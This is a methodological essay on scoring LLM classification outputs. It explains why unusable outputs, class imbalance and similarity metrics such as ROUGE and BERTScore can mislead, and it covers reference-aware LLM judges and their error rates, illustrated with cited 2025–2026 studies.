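*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tested models on sorting security threats into the categories of a scheme called STRIDE, and it reports unusable outputs as a separate rate. These include replies that were blank, broke off early, used labels outside the scheme, described the threat without classifying it, or gave a label that contradicted their own explanation.

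The separate rate is necessary because accuracy depends heavily on what the evaluator does with unusable outputs. If u is their share and a is the accuracy on the rest, then

accuracy with unusable outputs counted as errors = (1 − u) × a

A model that gives a usable label on 50 of 100 items, and the right label on 45, has an accuracy of 90% if the evaluator drops the unusable outputs and 45% if the evaluator counts them as errors. The 45% figure matters for a system that needs a label every time. The 90% figure is closer to the model's ability to classify, but it overstates that ability if the unusable outputs are mainly on hard items. *When Synthetic Users Fail* therefore reports accuracy both ways.

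Models can differ greatly in how often they give unusable replies. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which had models sort documents into sixteen categories, gpt-oss-20b gave an unusable reply on 9 of 38,377 documents and Mistral 7B on 2,771. The paper counted these replies as errors. Removing them raised Mistral's accuracy by about three points but did not reverse any comparison between prompts. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) drops unusable outputs but reports that 98.49% were usable, so readers know how much its scores cover.

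Two other practices are harder to defend. *ABCD* replaces a missing answer with a random one, which gives a model credit for some questions it never answered. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excludes unusable responses, such as contradictory answers or a character repeated endlessly, from its accuracy figures because the models were at fault. That is a reason to count those responses as errors.

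### One hundred reports

Suppose a model has to sort 100 incident reports, 10 urgent and 90 routine. It gives the same ten-word answer every time, "After careful review, I would classify this report as routine." The reference answers use the same template with the correct label at the end.

On the 90 routine reports, the output equals the reference, so ROUGE-1 is 1. On the 10 urgent ones, nine of the ten words match, so ROUGE-1 is 0.90. The mean ROUGE-1 is (90 × 1 + 10 × 0.90) / 100 = 0.99.

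A confusion matrix counts how often the model gave each label for each reference label. It can also include a column for unusable outputs, to show whether they cluster in one class.

| | Model: urgent | Model: routine | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: urgent | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Reference: routine | 0 | 90 | 0 |

The recall of a class is the share of its items that the model labels correctly:

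recall of a class = (items of that class labelled correctly) / (all items of that class)

Recall is 0/10 for urgent reports and 90/90 for routine ones. Average per-class recall, also called balanced accuracy, is the unweighted mean of the two, here 50%. The table adds two more invented models that use the same template. One always answers "urgent". The other is a working classifier that finds 8 of the 10 urgent reports but also marks 18 routine ones as urgent.

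| | Always "routine" | Always "urgent" | Working classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ROUGE-1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 10% | 80% |
| Recall, urgent | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Recall, routine | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Average per-class recall | 50% | 50% | 80% |

ROUGE-1 is above 0.9 for all three models, and a score of 0.99 doesn't reveal that the model missed every urgent report. Accuracy corrects for the template but not for class imbalance, so it still ranks the useless model above the working classifier. Recall on urgent reports reveals the failure, but a model can reach 100% by labeling every report urgent.

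Average per-class recall is the only single number in the table that ranks the working classifier first. But it gives the same score to a model that misses every emergency and one that raises 90 false alarms. It also doesn't show that only 8 of the working classifier's 26 alarms are real, which the confusion matrix would show.

Recall is also uncertain for small classes. With 10 urgent reports, a recall of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 94%, and classifying one more or one fewer of them correctly moves the average per-class recall by five points. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) warn that rare classes with few or unreliable labels can have too much influence on the average. The evaluator should therefore report the number of items in each class next to its recall.

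### Reading a sample

Someone then has to read some of the outputs, because every figure so far assumes that the rule extracted the labels correctly. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* reports a manual review of 500 responses from different tasks and model families. The parser had found an answer in 98.7% of them, with a false positive rate of 0.9%.

A purely random sample can miss the cases that matter. If the evaluator reads 20 of the 100 reports at random, there is about a one in ten chance that none is urgent. It is safer to draw some outputs from every cell of the confusion matrix, including the cells for correct answers, and then weight the error rates by cell size.

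### Comparing an output with the wrong answers too

A rule can't extract a label from an output such as "This can wait until the next regular review". Scoring the output only by its similarity to the reference would require a cut-off, which the earlier evidence suggests would be unreliable. *A-VERT* (Aguirre, Caso and colleagues, 2025) avoids a cut-off by also comparing the output with the wrong answers. Choosing the label the model finds most probable also compares the candidates, but it requires token probabilities, while A-VERT needs only the text.

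The evaluator first builds a group of correct texts and a group of wrong ones. Each answer appears in its plain form and inside typical sentences, such as one that begins "Therefore, the answer is". A scoring model then rates how similar the output is to every text in both groups, and each group keeps its highest rating:

group score = the highest similarity between the output and any text in the group

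The output counts as right if the correct group has the higher score.

In the running example, with the invented embeddings used earlier, "B contradicts A" had a BERTScore of 0.953 against the reference "B entails A", which would pass almost any cut-off. Comparing the groups helps because the wrong group contains "B contradicts A" itself, which a good scoring model should rate higher still. The high floor no longer matters, because it raises the scores of both groups. The method still requires a scoring model that can interpret paraphrases. ROUGE-L can't be used to match "A follows from B" to a label, because it gives 0.29 against all three.

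Aguirre and colleagues tested the method on answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B and GPT-OSS 20B to two multiple-choice tests and to bAbI, a set of simple reasoning questions without answer options. They measured how well it predicted human judgments of whether each of 16,380 answers corresponded to the reference. The 11 scoring models they tried were either embedding models or rerankers. An embedding model encodes each text separately, while a reranker processes both texts together and returns one relevance score.

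| Scoring model | Type | Parameters | Average per-class recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | reranker | 8 billion | 0.956 |
| gte-reranker-modernbert | reranker | 0.15 billion | 0.927 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | embedding | 8 billion | 0.847 |
| gte-modernbert | embedding | 0.15 billion | 0.742 |

The best reranker accepted 98.7% of the right answers. The average of its accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones was 0.956, which implies that it also accepted about 7.5% of the wrong answers. A-VERT's average scores on the subtasks of the three tests correlated strongly with the human averages (R² = 0.967 for a linear fit).

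Aguirre and colleagues report that A-VERT followed the human scores more closely than the tests' usual scoring methods did. The comparison is confounded, however, because the models were given worked examples in the prompt for the usual methods but not for A-VERT.

The method needs at least one wrong answer for every question. For bAbI, the researchers had to search the code that generates the questions to find plausible wrong answers. In a classification task, the other labels in the set can serve as wrong answers. Refusals are still a problem, because with only two groups the software has to place each refusal in one or the other. The researchers suggest adding more groups for such cases.

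The gap between the two group scores tended to be small when the best reranker was wrong, so an evaluator could send cases with a small gap to a person for review.

### A judge that sees the reference

An LLM judge can also grade answers that are worded freely. Its prompt should include the reference and ask whether the output is correct, not whether the reference supports every claim in it. Earlier results showed that both choices can greatly affect a judge's reliability.

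Very small models make poor judges unless trained for the task. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared several graders' verdicts with those of their large, human-checked judge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, an untrained Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters matched 50.2% of the judge's verdicts, and one with 14 billion matched 98.6%. An encoder with 0.21 billion parameters matched 98.5% after training on about a million graded answers. Asking the judges to reason before giving a verdict did not make them more accurate.

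Before trusting a judge, the evaluator should compare it with people on answers from every model and dataset in the test. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes such a check, in which annotators marked 100 answers per dataset from each of three models, 1,200 marks in all. The evaluator should then calculate the judge's error rates on right and wrong answers separately. If x is the true share of right answers, t the share of right answers that the judge passes, and f the share of wrong answers that it passes, then

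measured accuracy = t × x + f × (1 − x)

measured gap between two models = (t − f) × true gap

Collot and colleagues show why plain accuracy is a poor way to choose a judge. In one example, two judges look for violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contain one. Judge A catches 63 and wrongly flags 133 of the rest. Judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. B is more accurate overall (90% against 85%), but t − f, the share of violations caught minus the share of other responses wrongly flagged, is 0.61 for A and 0.49 for B. A true gap of 10 points between two models' violation rates would therefore shrink to 6.1 points under A and 4.9 under B. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy found the judge that ranked the models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy.

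The formula for the gap holds only if the judge makes errors at the same rate for every model. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time, and the judge passes every right answer. If it also passes 10% of one model's wrong answers and 30% of the other's, their measured accuracies are 73% and 79%. A judge that favors answers from its own model family, or long answers, could create such a difference. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) includes both biases in a list of known problems compiled from practitioners' guides. It also suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" when the evidence is insufficient.

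Judges also produce unusable outputs. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), the smallest of seven judges gave no readable verdict in 23% of its ratings. The judges' total error rates changed by at most 0.061 depending on whether unreadable verdicts were counted as passes, counted as failures or dropped.

On a closed label set, most outputs need no judge. The evaluator can accept bare labels by rule and send the judge only the outputs from which the rule extracted either nothing or a string outside the label set. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried their trained encoder as a fallback for failed extractions only. On multiple-choice questions, this raised agreement with the large judge from 88.8% to 90.5%, compared with 97.7% when the encoder graded everything. The gain was small because most of the errors arose after a successful extraction.

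### Labels and explanations

Many prompts ask for a label and a reason. A single similarity score for both would mostly measure the reason, because it has more words. The evaluator should first extract the label, score it by exact match, and report the result as the accuracy.

A similarity score can then help grade the explanations of correctly labelled outputs. A wrong classification can no longer score well, though the score may still fail to reflect a wrong number or a stray "not" in the reasoning. When comparing two models, the evaluator should use only the items that both labelled correctly. Otherwise, a weak model that gets only the easy items right would have its explanations graded on those items alone.

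Similarity scores also help find what changed after an update. The evaluator runs the old and new versions on the same items, compares their labels exactly, and then reads the new explanations that are least similar to the old ones. A low score means only that the text is different, and the new text may be better or worse.

When a system must reproduce prescribed wording, such as a legal notice, an n-gram metric is useful because it measures how much the output overlaps with that wording. A low score is then a reason to look at the text.

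### What practitioners do

Some practitioners would drop similarity scores from most evaluations. The advice page *Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* (2025) says they are not useful in most AI applications. It recommends reading failures and writing pass/fail checks for them. For example, a real-estate assistant might offer viewings that are not available, which a few lines of code can detect but a similarity score can't. The page still recommends similarity scores for search systems and for measuring how varied a model's outputs are. El Filali and Bedar call BERTScore and ROUGE "often counterproductive" because a fluent wrong answer can score well. Both sources argue from experience and examples, and neither reports its own experiment on the point.

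Other researchers use the scores only for limited purposes. Khan and Filkov (2026), in *Leveraging Language Models to Discover Evidence-Based Actions for OSS Sustainability*, had language models extract recommendations for open-source projects from research papers. They used BLEU, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and METEOR only to choose among four models and three prompting methods, by comparing the outputs with 42 reference recommendations. They call the scores a weak proxy for quality, since each reference is one of many valid wordings. For evidence of quality, they relied on two people who checked 100 of the chosen model's recommendations. That check can show whether the chosen model is good enough, but not whether a rejected model would have been better.

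In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) checked their metrics against human ratings before using them. Their model proposes repairs for vehicle warranty claims, and people rated how well each proposal matched the recorded repair in meaning. Spearman's rank correlation with those ratings was 0.733 for the cosine similarity of whole-text BERT embeddings, 0.724 for an LLM judge, 0.676 for BERTScore and 0.579 for BLEU. The researchers kept the top two metrics. By Kendall's τ the judge came first, at 0.678 against 0.607 for the embeddings, so the embeddings were not clearly better. The repairs are free text, and these correlations would not carry over to labels.

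In *CRISS*, Seth, Beheshti and colleagues (2026) consider similarity scores alongside several other measures. CRISS is a chatbot for cancer registrars, who turn medical records into standard codes. The researchers put 208 questions to 22 model configurations, some of which drew on a library of coding manuals. With access to the reference answer, two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, graded each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including correctness.

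| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, average of all models | 0.507 | 0.517 | 0.579 |
| Cosine similarity, average of all models | 0.386 | 0.388 | 0.446 |
| Judges' grade, best model | 4.39 | 4.25 | 2.94 |

Similarity scores rose on the hard questions while the judges' grades fell, so an evaluator who had only the similarity scores would have concluded that the models did best on the hard questions, when they actually did worst on them. Seth and colleagues explain that answers to hard questions used more of the terminology in the reference answers, but an answer can use that terminology and still apply the coding rules incorrectly.

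The other measures had problems too. Open models with access to the manuals scored higher on similarity than proprietary ones (a BERTScore of 0.580 against 0.540) and led the judges' ranking on hard questions. They also hedged or declined to answer less often (15.3% of cases against 23.1%), so part of their lead may come from committing to an answer more often. The judges' flag for invented citations was unreliable. When the researchers read flagged answers, they found some that contained no invented citation. The judges had not seen the manual passages that the models retrieved, so they had little way to check the citations.

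No experts graded the full set of answers, so the study can't show which measure was right where they conflicted. Many of the easy questions ask for a single code, such as C67.9 for a bladder tumour of unspecified location. The researchers favour BERTScore for these questions because it should recognise that "Bladder NOS" and "C67.9" mean the same thing. It would be simpler to use a lookup table of codes and their names, which would establish the match with certainty, and then score the answer by exact match.
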